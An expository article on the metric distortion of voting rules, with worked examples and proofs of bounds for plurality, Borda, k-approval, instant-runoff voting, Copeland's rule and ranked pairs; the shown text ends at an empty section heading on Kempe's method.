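# Metric distortion of voting rules

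## What is metric distortion, and why measure voting rules by it?

Metric distortion measures how badly a voting rule can do because it works from rankings alone. Voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The rule uses the rankings but not the distances. The best candidate is the one with the smallest total distance from the voters. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the total distance to the candidate it elects and the total distance to the best candidate. If a rule has distortion 5, the total distance to its winner is at most five times the total distance to the best candidate, whatever the distances are. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) introduced the measure to computational social choice, the field in which computer scientists study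 voting with the tools they use on algorithms.

Here, a voting rule is any procedure that picks a winner from voters' rankings of the candidates. Plurality elects the candidate ranked first most often. The Borda count gives candidates points based on their position on each ballot, and Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head majority wins. These rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots, so it matters which is better.

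The traditional way to compare voting rules is by axioms, properties that a fair rule ought to have, but this soon leads to difficulties. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then two voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s showed that modest-looking requirements can be impossible to satisfy together. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that such results establish what no rule can achieve but help less in choosing among existing rules. A number such as distortion puts any two rules on one scale and gives designers something to minimise.

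*Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual reason for not asking voters how strongly they feel: people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences and much easier to compare and order the options. Ballots therefore record order, so a voter who barely prefers a to b submits the same ballot as one who dreads b.

### Voters and candidates as points

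The idea of placing voters in a space is much older than distortion. Enelow and Hinich (1984), in *The Spatial Theory of Voting*, set out a theory of elections based on self-interested choice, in which voters evaluate candidates or policies and candidates shape their appeals to win votes. In the usual version, opinions are positions on a left–right line, or on several issues at once, and each voter favours the closest candidate. The space can also be physical, as in an example from Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, of a neighbourhood choosing where to build a facility. Each resident's cost is their distance from the site.

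*Euclidean Revealed Preferences* formally tested the plain version as a description of how people vote, and strongly rejected it in all three US national elections examined. Metric distortion assumes far less about the space, which may have any number of dimensions and any shape, so long as distances obey a few basic rules. Anshelevich and colleagues noted in 2015 that every possible set of rankings fits some such space. If all distances lie between 1 and 2, the triangle inequality holds automatically, because any two of them add up to at least 2. So we can put each voter's favourite at distance 1, the last choice at distance 2, and the rest in between in the order of the ballot.

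Any set of ballots is therefore consistent with the model. The model's real assumption is that the harm an outcome does to a voter equals a distance. That assumption is open to objection and is discussed separately later.

### The definitions

An election has *n* voters and *m* candidates, and each voter ranks all the candidates. Write d(v, x) for the distance between voter v and candidate x. A **metric** is a distance function that is never negative, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality: going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Two distinct points may lie at distance zero, so that a voter can stand exactly where a candidate stands. (Mathematicians would call this a pseudometric.)

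A metric is **consistent** with the election if every voter is at least as close to each candidate as to any candidate further down the ballot:

if v ranks x above y, then d(v, x) ≤ d(v, y).

The definition allows ties, which mainly saves proofs from carrying tiny distances around. The **social cost** of a candidate is the sum of all voters' distances to that candidate,

SC(x) = Σ d(v, x), summed over all voters v,

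and the **optimal candidate**, o, is the one with the lowest social cost. Taking the average in place of the sum changes nothing, since both sides of the ratio shrink by the same factor. Nor does the unit of distance matter. Adding costs across people does presuppose that one voter's costs are comparable with another's, and that a low total is the right aim. Boutilier and colleagues say openly that such assumptions do not suit every election.

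The **metric distortion** of a rule f is then

distortion(f) = sup SC(f's winner) / SC(o),

where the supremum, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, runs over all elections and all metrics consistent with them. A **deterministic rule** names one winner. A **randomized rule** outputs a lottery over candidates, and its expected social cost takes the winner's place in the formula.

Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, suggests thinking of the metric as chosen by an adversary. After the rule picks a winner, the adversary places the voters and candidates to make that winner look as bad as possible, subject to the ballots. A guarantee of 5 has to hold in every metric consistent with the ballots. The adversary can make any candidate x optimal unless every voter ranks the same rival above x. A rule therefore cannot aim to find the optimal candidate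 o, and must instead choose a candidate who is tolerable whoever o turns out to be.

This is also the best defence of the framework against the objection that real voters and candidates are not points in a metric space. Cai and colleagues argue that robustness matters more than realism, since a rule that does passably in every metric space consistent with the votes is unlikely to be behaving unreasonably. But distortion measures only the worst case, so it doesn't reflect that a rule with distortion 5 may do far better in nearly every real election.

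### Two voters who disagree

An election with two candidates, a and b, and two voters is enough to show that some loss is unavoidable. One voter ranks a first and the other ranks b first. The ballots favour neither candidate, so suppose the rule elects a. The adversary then places the candidates 2 units apart, b's supporter at b, and a's supporter midway between the candidates.

| | Distance to a | Distance to b |
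|---|---|---|
| Voter who prefers a (midway) | 1 | 1 |
| Voter who prefers b (at b) | 2 | 0 |
| Social cost | 3 | 1 |

The winner's total distance from the voters is three times the loser's. If the rule had elected b, the mirror image of this arrangement would have given the same ratio, so no deterministic rule can guarantee better than 3. Moving the midway voter slightly towards a breaks the tie and still leaves the ratio as close to 3 as one likes. The argument does not depend on the number of voters, and Anshelevich and colleagues ran it in 2015 with half of the voters on each side. Since all the voters and candidates in this example lie on a line, the bound holds for deterministic rules even if politics is known to be one-dimensional.

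A lottery does better because the adversary has to fix the metric before the draw. Suppose the rule elects a with probability q. In the metric above, where b costs 1, the expected cost is

3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q.

In the mirror image, where a has social cost 1, the lottery's distortion is 3 − 2q. The two distortions add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and a fair coin makes both exactly 2. Anshelevich and Postl (2015) used this pair of mirrored metrics in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* to prove that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2. This is a lower bound, and the best possible guarantee could well be higher than 2 with more candidates.

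### The support bound

The triangle inequality limits how bad a winner can be. Let w be the winner, o the optimal candidate and D the distance between them, and suppose that a fraction p of the voters prefer w to o.

Start with those supporters of w. Each is at least as close to w as to o, and the trip from w to o by way of the voter is at least D long. So D ≤ d(v, w) + d(v, o) ≤ 2·d(v, o), which puts the voter at least D/2 away from o. There are pn such voters, and therefore

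SC(o) ≥ pn · D/2.

In words, the optimal candidate cannot be cheap if many people prefer somebody far away from it.

The remaining (1 − p)n voters prefer o, perhaps strongly, but their distance to w has a ceiling. They can always go to o first and then on to w, so d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + D. For the supporters of w the extra D is unnecessary, since w is already at least as close as o. Summing over everyone gives

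SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + (1 − p)n · D.

The first inequality, rearranged, is nD ≤ 2·SC(o)/p. Put that into the second and the unknown distance D disappears:

SC(w) ≤ (1 + 2(1 − p)/p) · SC(o) = (2/p − 1) · SC(o).

We call this the support bound. Anshelevich and colleagues proved it in their 2015 paper, using numbers of voters instead of fractions, and many later arguments rely on it. The ballots determine everything on its right-hand side except the cost of o.

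If half of the voters prefer w to o, the bound is 2/(1/2) − 1 = 3. Electing the majority's choice between two candidates therefore has distortion exactly 3, and the two-voter example is the worst case. If only a tenth of the voters prefer w to o, the bound is 2/(1/10) − 1 = 19. Ten voters can attain this bound if the candidates are 2 units apart, with nine voters at o and one midway between the candidates. The cost of o is then 1, and the cost of w is 1 + 9 × 2 = 19. A rule can therefore have high distortion if it can elect someone whom very few voters prefer to the best candidate.

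A **Condorcet winner** is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. If the Condorcet winner is o, there is no loss. Otherwise the Condorcet winner beats o, so p is above one half and the cost is below three times the optimum. Electing the Condorcet winner doesn't require knowing which candidate is o, and it would be a complete solution if a Condorcet winner always existed.

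The support bound is not always reached, because the rest of the ballots can rule out the worst case. In Condorcet's cycle of three voters, electing a gives a support bound of 5 against c, because only one voter in three prefers a to c. The true figure is lower. To reach 5, the adversary would have to place both of c's supporters exactly at c. One of them ranks b above c, so b would have to be there too. But the other ranks b below a, so that voter cannot be at the same spot as b while a is far away. Munagala and Wang proved that in elections with this kind of rotational symmetry, every candidate is within a factor of 3 of the optimum.

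Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl could prove only that Copeland's rule always picks a candidate within a factor of 5 of the best, but they conjectured that a factor of 3 was achievable. They proposed a rule called ranked pairs, which locks in head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest and skips any that would create a cycle. Ranked pairs does not achieve 3, but Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) proved in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* that a new rule does.

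### What happens without distances

A constant bound of 3, whatever the number of candidates, is more remarkable when compared with what happens without the triangle inequality. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voters with general utilities. In their model, each voter assigns a non-negative number to each candidate and ranks the candidates by those numbers, and the goal is to elect the candidate with the highest total. The **utilitarian distortion** of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's.

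If there is no limit on the values voters can assign to candidates, no deterministic rule can guarantee a limit on the loss. In the earlier example of two voters who disagree, suppose the rule elects a. If a's supporter values a at 1, while b's supporter values b at a million and a at 0, the rule loses a factor of a million, and a higher value for b would make the loss even larger. Lotteries can reduce the loss, but only to a limited extent. Boutilier and colleagues consider an election in which each of the m candidates is some voter's first choice. Any lottery gives some candidate a chance of at most 1/m, and one voter may value that candidate enormously and every other candidate at 0, so the loss can reach a factor of about m.

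The standard fix is to require each voter's utilities to sum to one. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes a split electorate with two candidates, in which a's supporters assign about 1/2 to each candidate and b's supporters assign everything to b. Electing a then yields about a third of the total utility that electing b would, the same factor of 3 as in the metric case.

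The resemblance ends as candidates are added. The best possible deterministic guarantee under this normalization is of order m², and plurality attains it. The upper half of the proof takes two lines:

- The plurality winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those voters must value their favourite at 1/m or more, so the winner's total is at least n/m².
- No candidate's total can exceed n, so the ratio is at most m².

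To prove the lower bound, the survey describes an election in which m − 2 candidates split the first places equally and the other two split the second places. Whoever wins, there are utilities under which the winner gets at most 1/m from each of n/(m − 2) voters and nothing from the rest, while another candidate gets 1/2 from each of about half the voters. The ratio is then at least about m(m − 2)/4. With ten candidates, this means no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below about 20. Plurality guarantees 100, and the metric figure is 3. Lotteries reduce the distortion under normalized utilities to about the square root of m, and Boutilier and colleagues proved that they cannot do much better.

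Stranger still, rules that look better than plurality do worse. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe the tension: plurality throws away most of the ballot and lets spoilers decide elections, yet its order of m² is optimal for deterministic rules, while Borda and Copeland have no finite bound at all. A small election shows how this can happen. Let three voters rank four candidates as follows:

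- a, b, c, d
- c, b, d, a
- d, b, a, c

Candidate b beats each of the others by two votes to one, so b is the Condorcet winner, and both Borda and Copeland elect b. But if every voter gives their whole unit of utility to their first choice, b's total is 0 and each of the others has 1, so the ratio is infinite.

If the same three ballots reflect distances instead, the support bound puts b's cost at no more than twice the optimum, because two thirds of the voters prefer b to any given rival. The bound holds because distances link the voters' costs. b could be much worse than a only if b were far from a. But the two voters who prefer b to a would then be at least half that distance from a, so a would have a high cost too. Utilities have no such link. The first voter's utility for a doesn't constrain the other two voters' utilities for a, even when each voter's utilities are normalized to sum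 to one.

A bound proved for distances also does not convert into one for utilities by a change of sign. In the two-voter example, if utility is 2 minus distance, the totals are 1 for a and 3 for b, a ratio of 3. If utility is 10 minus distance, the totals are 17 and 19, a ratio of about 1.1. The ratio changes because the zero point has moved, even though the voters, the ballots and the gaps between outcomes are the same.

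## How badly can plurality, Borda and instant-runoff voting do?

If a fraction p of voters prefer the winner to the optimal candidate, the support bound limits the distortion to at most 2/p − 1. Finding a rule's distortion is therefore largely a matter of finding how small p can get, and for the most familiar rules p can be very small.

### Plurality

With m candidates, the plurality winner w has at least n/m first places. Those voters all prefer w to o, so p is at least 1/m and

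SC(w) ≤ (2m − 1) · SC(o).

An election can reach this bound with candidates at only two locations. Candidate o and m − 2 others are at the first, and w is 2 units away at the second. All but 1/m of the voters are at the first location, and they divide their votes equally among the m − 1 candidates there, so each candidate gets 1/m of all votes. The remaining voters are midway between the two locations and vote for w.

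Suppose an election has five candidates and five equal groups of voters. Four groups are at distance 0 from o and 2 from w, while the fifth is at distance 1 from both. Counting each group as one voter, the cost of o is 1 and the cost of w is 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, which is 2m − 1. All five candidates tie, but one extra voter at the midpoint makes w the winner. With 100 voters in each of the four groups and 101 at the midpoint, the ratio of w's cost to o's is 901/101, or about 8.9.

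This is ordinary vote splitting. Any one of the four candidates at the popular spot would beat w by 400 votes to 101 in a two-way race. Adding more candidates like them raises the factor, which can reach 39 with twenty candidates.

The calculation assumes that people vote for their true favourite. Voters who had seen a poll might well abandon three of the four similar candidates. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, model this as a series of daily plurality votes. Everyone sees the totals after each vote and may switch candidates in the next. They construct simple switching rules that lead the electorate to a candidate whose distortion is below a constant that does not depend on the number of candidates.

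### Borda

The Borda count uses the whole ballot. A first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. Despite this extra information, Borda's worst-case distortion is the same as plurality's.

To see how little support a Borda winner needs, compare w's points with o's, ballot by ballot. A voter who prefers w can put w at most m − 1 points ahead, by ranking w first and o last. A voter who prefers o puts o at least 1 point ahead. If w wins, then

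p(m − 1) ≥ (1 − p) · 1,

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/m. The support bound again gives 2m − 1.

For the matching election, let 1/m of the voters rank w first and o last, and let the rest rank o first and w second. With five candidates and five voters the points are:

| | Ballot | Points for w | Points for o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | w, x, y, z, o | 4 | 0 |
| Four voters | o, w, x, y, z | 3 each | 4 each |
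| Total | | 16 | 16 |

The other candidates trail with 11, 6 and 1 points. With m candidates, w and o each average (m − 1)²/m points per voter, so they always tie.

Now suppose everyone is on a line, with candidate o and the four voters at 0, the single voter at 1, and w, x, y and z at 2. These distances are consistent with the ballots because the four voters are nearest to o and the single voter is equally far from every candidate. The cost of o is 1 and the cost of w is 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, as before. With 400 voters at 0 and 101 at 1, w wins by 1,604 points to 1,600, even though almost four fifths of the voters rank o first.

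The example also works without ties in distance. If w, x, y and z are at 2, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, and the single voter is at 1.02, every voter has a strict preference that matches the table, and the ratio is still about 8.8.

Anshelevich and colleagues proved both bounds in 2015. Skowron and Elkind, in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (2017), later obtained both bad elections from a single construction. The two elections have the same locations and voters, and differ only in where the group of similar candidates is placed. Plurality does badly when the group is at the good location, because the candidates there split the vote, while Borda does badly when the group is at the bad location.

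This happens because Borda treats the number of candidates ranked between two others as a measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. The voter at the midpoint hardly cares who wins, but that ballot puts w four points ahead of o. Each voter at 0 is at distance 2 from w and distance 0 from o, but their ballot puts o only one point ahead. If x, y and z dropped out, o would win by four votes to one. Each additional near-copy of w reduces the support w needs, from a half with two candidates to a fifth with five and a twentieth with twenty. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) also attributes the linear growth of Borda's distortion to such irrelevant alternatives, which matter less when votes are noisy.

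### Approving a fixed number of candidates

Under k-approval, every voter gives one point to each of their top k candidates, where k is more than 1 and less than m, the number of candidates. Veto is the case k = m − 1, in which each voter in effect votes against one candidate. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that these rules have distortion 2n − 1, where n is the number of voters, so their distortion can't be bounded in terms of m alone.

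The upper bound needs at least one voter who prefers w to o, so that p is at least 1/n. If every voter ranked o above w, every voter who gave w a point would also give o one, so w could win only through a tie-break. For example, if k is 2 and all the voters rank o first and w second, both candidates get n points and the tie-break could elect w. The voters could all be located exactly at o, which would make the ratio infinite. The bound of 2n − 1 therefore applies only if the tie-break never picks a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate.

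Three candidates are enough for the lower bound. Suppose 999 voters rank them o, w, x and one voter ranks them w, x, o. With k = 2, which is the same as the veto rule for three candidates, w wins with 1,000 points to 999 for o. Suppose also that the 999 voters are at the same point as o, that w and x share a point 2 units away, and that the last voter is midway between the two points. Then o has a cost of 1 and w has a cost of 1 + 999 × 2 = 1,999.

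A single nearly indifferent voter has overruled the other 999, who had to give w the same credit as their favourite because the length of the ballot is fixed. Voters who can choose how many candidates to approve may avoid this problem if they also know something about each other. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) describes a mechanism by Anagnostides and colleagues in which voters in effect lengthen their lists of approved candidates until some candidate has the approval of half the electorate. Its distortion is at most 5. The paper's own protocol, in which voters see a plurality poll, has a distortion of 2 + √5, or about 4.24, at its best setting.

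### Can a better set of points fix the problem?

Plurality, Borda, k-approval and veto are all **positional scoring rules**. Under such a rule, each position on a ballot is worth a fixed number of points, a higher position is never worth fewer points than a lower one, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Eurovision picks its winners this way. Plurality fails because it gives first place too much weight, and Borda fails because it gives first place too little, so an intermediate scale might avoid both failures.

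Skowron and Elkind proved that none does. Every positional scoring rule has distortion at least

1 + 2√(ln m − 1),

even if all the voters and candidates lie on a line. Their proof uses the two locations from the plurality and Borda examples, with z candidates at the good spot and the other m − z at the bad one. For each voter midway between the spots there are R voters at the good one, so the distortion is 1 + 2R if a candidate from the bad spot wins. The question is how large R can be.

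Scale the points so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, and write s(j) for the value of position j. The midway voters all rank the same bad candidate b first. The voters at the good spot rank the z candidates there on top, in rotation, and then b. Per midway voter, b therefore scores 1 + R · s(z + 1). Each good candidate scores the average of the bottom z values from a midway voter and the average of the top z values from each voter at the good spot. So b wins whenever

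R < (1 − average of bottom z) / (average of top z − s(z + 1)).

Let λ stand for 1/√(ln m − 1). There are two cases.

- **Second place is worth more than 1 − λ.** Put one candidate at the good spot, as in the Borda example. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 − s(2), which is less than λ, so R can be as large as 1/λ.
- **Second place is worth 1 − λ or less.** The bottom z values then average at most 1 − λ, and the numerator is at least λ. It remains to find a z for which the denominator is at most λ². Suppose there were none. Then the average of the top z values would always exceed the next value by more than λ², and including that next value would pull the average down by more than λ²/(z + 1). Over the whole ballot these falls would add up to more than λ²(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m), which is more than λ²(ln m − 1) = 1. But the average starts at 1 and can't become negative. So a suitable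 z exists, and R can again get as close as one likes to λ/λ² = 1/λ.

The rule elects a candidate from the bad spot if the first few positions are worth nearly the same and many candidates are at that spot. It also does so if the points drop steeply after first place and many candidates at the good spot split the vote.

The theorem settles whether any scoring rule has constant distortion, a question Anshelevich and colleagues had left open. But the bound is small for elections of ordinary size, so it does not rule out a scoring rule with low distortion in those elections. It is about 3.3 for ten candidates and 4.8 for a hundred, and it exceeds 5, the distortion of Copeland's rule, only when there are at least 149 candidates.

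But the best scoring rule Skowron and Elkind found was the harmonic rule, which Boutilier and colleagues had introduced for general utilities. It gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Its distortion is at least of order m/ln m and at most of order m/√(ln m), so it grows only a little more slowly than plurality's.

The upper bound depends on the case where nearly all voters are close to o. These voters rank only o's near neighbours above o. If o is usually high on their ballots, o scores well, and if o is usually low, the neighbours above o share so many points that at least one of them must have a good total. A distant candidate can therefore win only if the fraction of voters who are not close to o is of order √(ln m)/m or more, whereas under plurality a fraction 1/m was enough. Skowron and Elkind left open whether another scoring rule could do as well as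 instant-runoff voting.

### Instant-runoff voting

**Instant-runoff voting** counts first choices in rounds. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next surviving choice, until one candidate is left. Distortion papers usually call it STV, for single transferable vote, although that name also covers a method for filling several seats. Anagnostides and colleagues mention its use in national elections in Australia, Ireland and India, and for the Academy Awards.

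Instant-runoff voting handles both earlier examples well. When four similar candidates split 400 votes, those votes transfer to one of them as the other three are eliminated, and that candidate beats w by 400 to 101. In the Borda example, o wins because 400 of the 501 voters rank o first.

Skowron and Elkind proved that, in general, the distortion of instant-runoff voting with m candidates is at most of order log m. Anagnostides and colleagues later gave a simpler proof by following the voters nearest to the optimal candidate o through the count. Let D be the distance from o to the winner w, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m (roughly ln m), and set r = D/(4H + 2). Suppose that more than half of the voters were within r of o, and call them the inner voters.

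1. At the start, each inner voter supports a candidate less than 2r from o, because their favourite is at least as close to them as o is.
2. At any later stage, two candidates with support among the inner voters differ in their distance from o by at most 2r. An inner voter whose candidate drops out therefore moves to one at most 2r farther away.
3. With k candidates left, the one who drops out has at most n/k votes, and so takes along less than a fraction 2/k of the inner voters. The average distance from o to the inner voters' candidates rises by less than 4r/k.
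4. Adding up the rounds, that average stays below 4Hr. No inner voter ever supports a candidate as far away as (4H + 2)r, which is where w is.

But w cannot win if more than half of the voters never support it. So at least half of the voters are at distance r or more from o, and the total distance from the voters to o is at least nr/2. The total distance to w is at most nD greater, so the ratio of the total for w to the total for o is at most 1 + 2D/r = 8H + 5.

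As it stands, this guarantee is useful mainly in elections with many candidates. For ten candidates it is about 28, worse than plurality's 19, and it is better than plurality's only when there are at least 17 candidates. For a hundred candidates it is about 46, against 199 for plurality.

### An election that instant-runoff voting gets wrong

The proof leaves open the possibility that voters move a little farther from o with each elimination. Skowron and Elkind built an election in which this happens. The candidates form a tree, with one candidate at each node, and one extra candidate, c, has a direct link to every node in the bottom layer. The distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path between them. A version with four layers has 596 candidates and 684 voters:

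| Layer | Candidates | Voters at each | Distance to the top | Distance to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 432 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 144 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 18 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Top | 1 | 36 | 0 | 4 |

Candidate c is the best choice, because most of the voters are in the bottom layer, one step away from c. But c is nobody's first choice and drops out first. The bottom-layer candidates have one vote each and drop out next, and their votes transfer to the second layer. Each second-layer candidate now has four votes, the same as each third-layer candidate. If the second layer drops out first, each third-layer candidate has 36 votes, the same as the top candidate. Once the third layer drops out too, the top candidate has everyone's vote. The top candidate wins only if the ties are broken this way, but Skowron and Elkind count a candidate as a winner if some way of breaking ties leads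 to that result.

The typical voter's distance to the top grows with the number of layers, while the average distance to c stays below a constant. The distortion of instant-runoff voting therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, which is of order √(log m), and has no constant bound.

The ratio grows very slowly, however. In the four-layer version the total distance is 1,656 to the winner and 1,080 to c, a ratio of only 1.5. With six layers and about 1.8 million candidates the ratio is 2.5. It first exceeds 3, the lowest distortion that any deterministic rule can guarantee, with eight layers and almost 90 billion candidates. The tree therefore proves a result about the limit that has almost no bearing on real elections. Skowron and Elkind themselves judged the rule acceptable for a moderate number of candidates.

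### Does the dimension of the space matter?

The tree also requires an unusual space, because its 432 bottom-layer candidates are all at distance 1 from c and distance 2 from one another. In Euclidean space, at most two points can be placed this way, on opposite sides of c. Skowron and Elkind therefore asked whether instant-runoff voting does better in low-dimensional spaces, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that it does.

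They measured the dimension of a space by its **doubling dimension** d, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of half the radius needed to cover any ball in the space. For ordinary space, d is proportional to the usual dimension. They proved that the distortion of instant-runoff voting is at most of order d · log log m. With base-2 logarithms, log log m is only about 4 for a million candidates. They conjectured that the distortion is at most of order d, without the log log m factor. They also adapted the tree to show that the distortion can be as large as order √d.

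Low dimension helps because it limits how much farther away a voter's next candidate can be. If many voters in a small region support many different candidates, most of them have neighbours who support somebody else. When a voter's candidate is eliminated, the neighbour's candidate is still available and is almost as close.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the distortion of instant-runoff on a line is at most 15, whatever the number of candidates. Suppose that the winner w is at distance D from the optimal candidate o and that more than half of the voters are within D/7 of o. When the last candidate within D/7 of o drops out, those voters move to the nearest survivor on their left or right. If both survivors are within 3D/7 of o, one of them now has at least a quarter of all the votes. For that candidate to drop out later, w and at least one other distant candidate must each have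 at least a quarter of the votes, none of them from the voters near o. This is impossible, because the voters near o already make up more than half of the electorate. A similar count covers the case where only one of the survivors is that close. So at least half of the voters are D/7 or more from o, and the ratio is at most 1 + 2 × 7 = 15. Anagnostides and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant.

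They also note that their results agree with earlier experiments by Elkind and others, in which instant-runoff voting did well on a two-dimensional map of opinions. Unlike instant-runoff voting, plurality, Borda, k-approval and veto have no better worst case in low dimensions, since their worst elections already fit on a line.

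## Why does Copeland's rule do better, and how far can head-to-head results go?

Like plurality and Borda, Copeland's rule can elect someone whom very few voters prefer to the optimal candidate o. In an election described below, the Copeland winner loses to o by 1,000 votes to 1. But the rule's distortion is 5 for any number of candidates, because a Copeland winner who loses to o always beats some candidate who beats o.

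Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most two-way races. In *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century. They add that electing the candidate with the most votes across all the races gives the Borda count. Both are **tournament rules**, which use only the head-to-head results. Copeland's rule is **unweighted** because it uses only who won each race, while Borda is **weighted** because it also uses the margins.

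The **uncovered set** contains every candidate w who, against each rival y, either beats y or beats some third candidate x who beats y. A Copeland winner always belongs to it. If w is outside the set, some rival y beats both w and everyone w beats. Then y has more wins than w, so w is not a Copeland winner.

### From two majorities to a factor of 5

If the Copeland winner w beats o, the support bound gives a factor of 3. Otherwise, w beats some x who beats o. Applying the support bound to each of these two wins shows that w's total distance to the voters is at most 3 times x's, and x's is at most 3 times o's, which gives a factor of 9.

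But the two worst cases cannot occur together. For x's total distance from the voters to be three times o's, half of the voters must be at o and the other half midway between o and x. For w's total distance to be three times x's, half of the voters must be at x, but the first case puts no voters there.

Anshelevich and colleagues brought the factor down to 5 by treating separately the cases where x is nearer to o than w is and where it is not. A shorter proof comes from a method of Kempe's. It relies on one inequality, which holds for any voters u and v and any candidate c:

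d(u, c) ≤ d(u, o) + d(v, o) + d(v, c).

The right-hand side is the length of a trip from u to o, on to v, and from there to c. Let A be a group of exactly half the voters, all of whom prefer w to x, and let B be a group of exactly half the voters, all of whom prefer x to o. The groups may overlap. (If the number of voters is odd, count everyone twice.)

1. Pair each voter outside A with a voter in A, and apply the inequality to each pair with c = w. Adding up the pairs, and then the distances of A's own members, gives SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + 2 × (A's total distance to w).
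2. Everyone in A is at least as close to w as to x. So SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + 2 × (A's total distance to x).
3. Members of A who are also in B are at least as close to x as to o. Pair each remaining member v of A with a voter u who is in B but not in A. Since u is at least as close to x as to o, the inequality gives d(v, x) ≤ d(v, o) + 2·d(u, o).
4. A's total distance to x is therefore at most A's total distance to o, plus twice the distance to o of the voters in B but not in A. Nobody appears in both parts, so this is at most 2·SC(o), and SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + 4·SC(o) = 5·SC(o).

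The proof uses only the fact that the Copeland winner is uncovered, so the same bound holds for every rule that elects from the uncovered set.

The last two steps also show how to build the worst election. A voter's distance to o counts five times only if the voter is in B but not in A, so such voters should account for all of o's cost. We can put w, o and x on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with 500 voters at 0 and another 500 at 1. One more voter is off the line, 2 units from every candidate.

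| Voters | Ballot | Distance to o | Distance to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at o | o, w, x | 0 | 2 |
| 500 midway between o and x | x, o, w | 1 | 3 |
| 1 off the line | w, x, o | 2 | 2 |
| Social cost | | 502 | 2,502 |

Candidate w beats x by 501 to 500, x beats o by 501 to 500, and o beats w by 1,000 to 1. Each candidate has one win, so Copeland's rule may elect w, whose total distance from the voters is 4.98 times that of o. As the two large groups of voters grow, the ratio approaches 5.

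A better tie-break would not help, because the cycle looks the same from every candidate's position and the adversary can choose ballots that put whoever wins in the place of w. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala concluded in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2017) that no deterministic unweighted tournament rule can have distortion below 5. Copeland's rule therefore has the lowest distortion possible for a rule of this kind.

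Copeland's rule also has guarantees for measures other than total distance. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the median voter's distance from its winner is again at most 5 times the lowest that any candidate could achieve, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee a smaller factor. Plurality and Borda have no finite bound for the median when there are three or more candidates. Goel and colleagues showed that, for every k, the total distance of the k voters farthest from Copeland's winner is at most 5 times the smallest such total for any candidate.

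### Ranked pairs and a failed conjecture

A voting rule can avoid electing a candidate who loses 1,000 to 1 by taking margins into account. Ranked pairs does this by locking in the most lopsided results first. In the election above, it starts with o's win over w, so w cannot be elected. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that ranked pairs has distortion 3 whenever no majority cycle contains more than four candidates, and they hoped that this bound holds in general.

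It was reasonable to hope that ranked pairs had a distortion of 3, because if it elects w even though o beats w, a chain of head-to-head wins must lead from w to o, each at least as large as o's win over w. Charikar and colleagues explain that a proof of this bound works when the chain has one candidate in the middle. With more candidates in the middle, a single voter's distance to o may have to account for two separate stretches of the chain, and it may be long enough only for the longer one.

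Goel and colleagues found an election with five candidates, the smallest number possible, in which ranked pairs exceeds 3. With 301 voters it looks like this:

| Voters | Ballot | Distance to w | Distance to o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | z, o, x, y, w | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | o, y, z, w, x | 4 | 0 |
| 101 | w, x, y, z, o | 2 | 2 |
| Social cost | | 1,102 | 302 |

Candidate w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats o, each by 201 votes to 100. In every other pair, the candidate later in that chain wins by 200 to 101. Ranked pairs locks in the four slightly larger wins first, then rejects the other results because each would complete a cycle. It therefore elects w, who beats only one of four rivals and whose total distance from the voters is 3.65 times that of o. Copeland's rule would elect o or z, who have three wins each.

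Longer chains raise the ratio. With 2k + 1 candidates and k + 2 voters, it is (5k + 4)/(k + 4), which is 4.85 with 201 candidates and tends to 5 as k grows. The **Schulze method**, which also relies on chains, does badly in the same elections. It rates a chain by its weakest result, and elects a candidate whose best chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's best chain back. Goel and colleagues conjectured that no deterministic weighted tournament rule could have distortion below 5, in which case knowing the margins would not have helped to get below that figure.

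### Kempe's method

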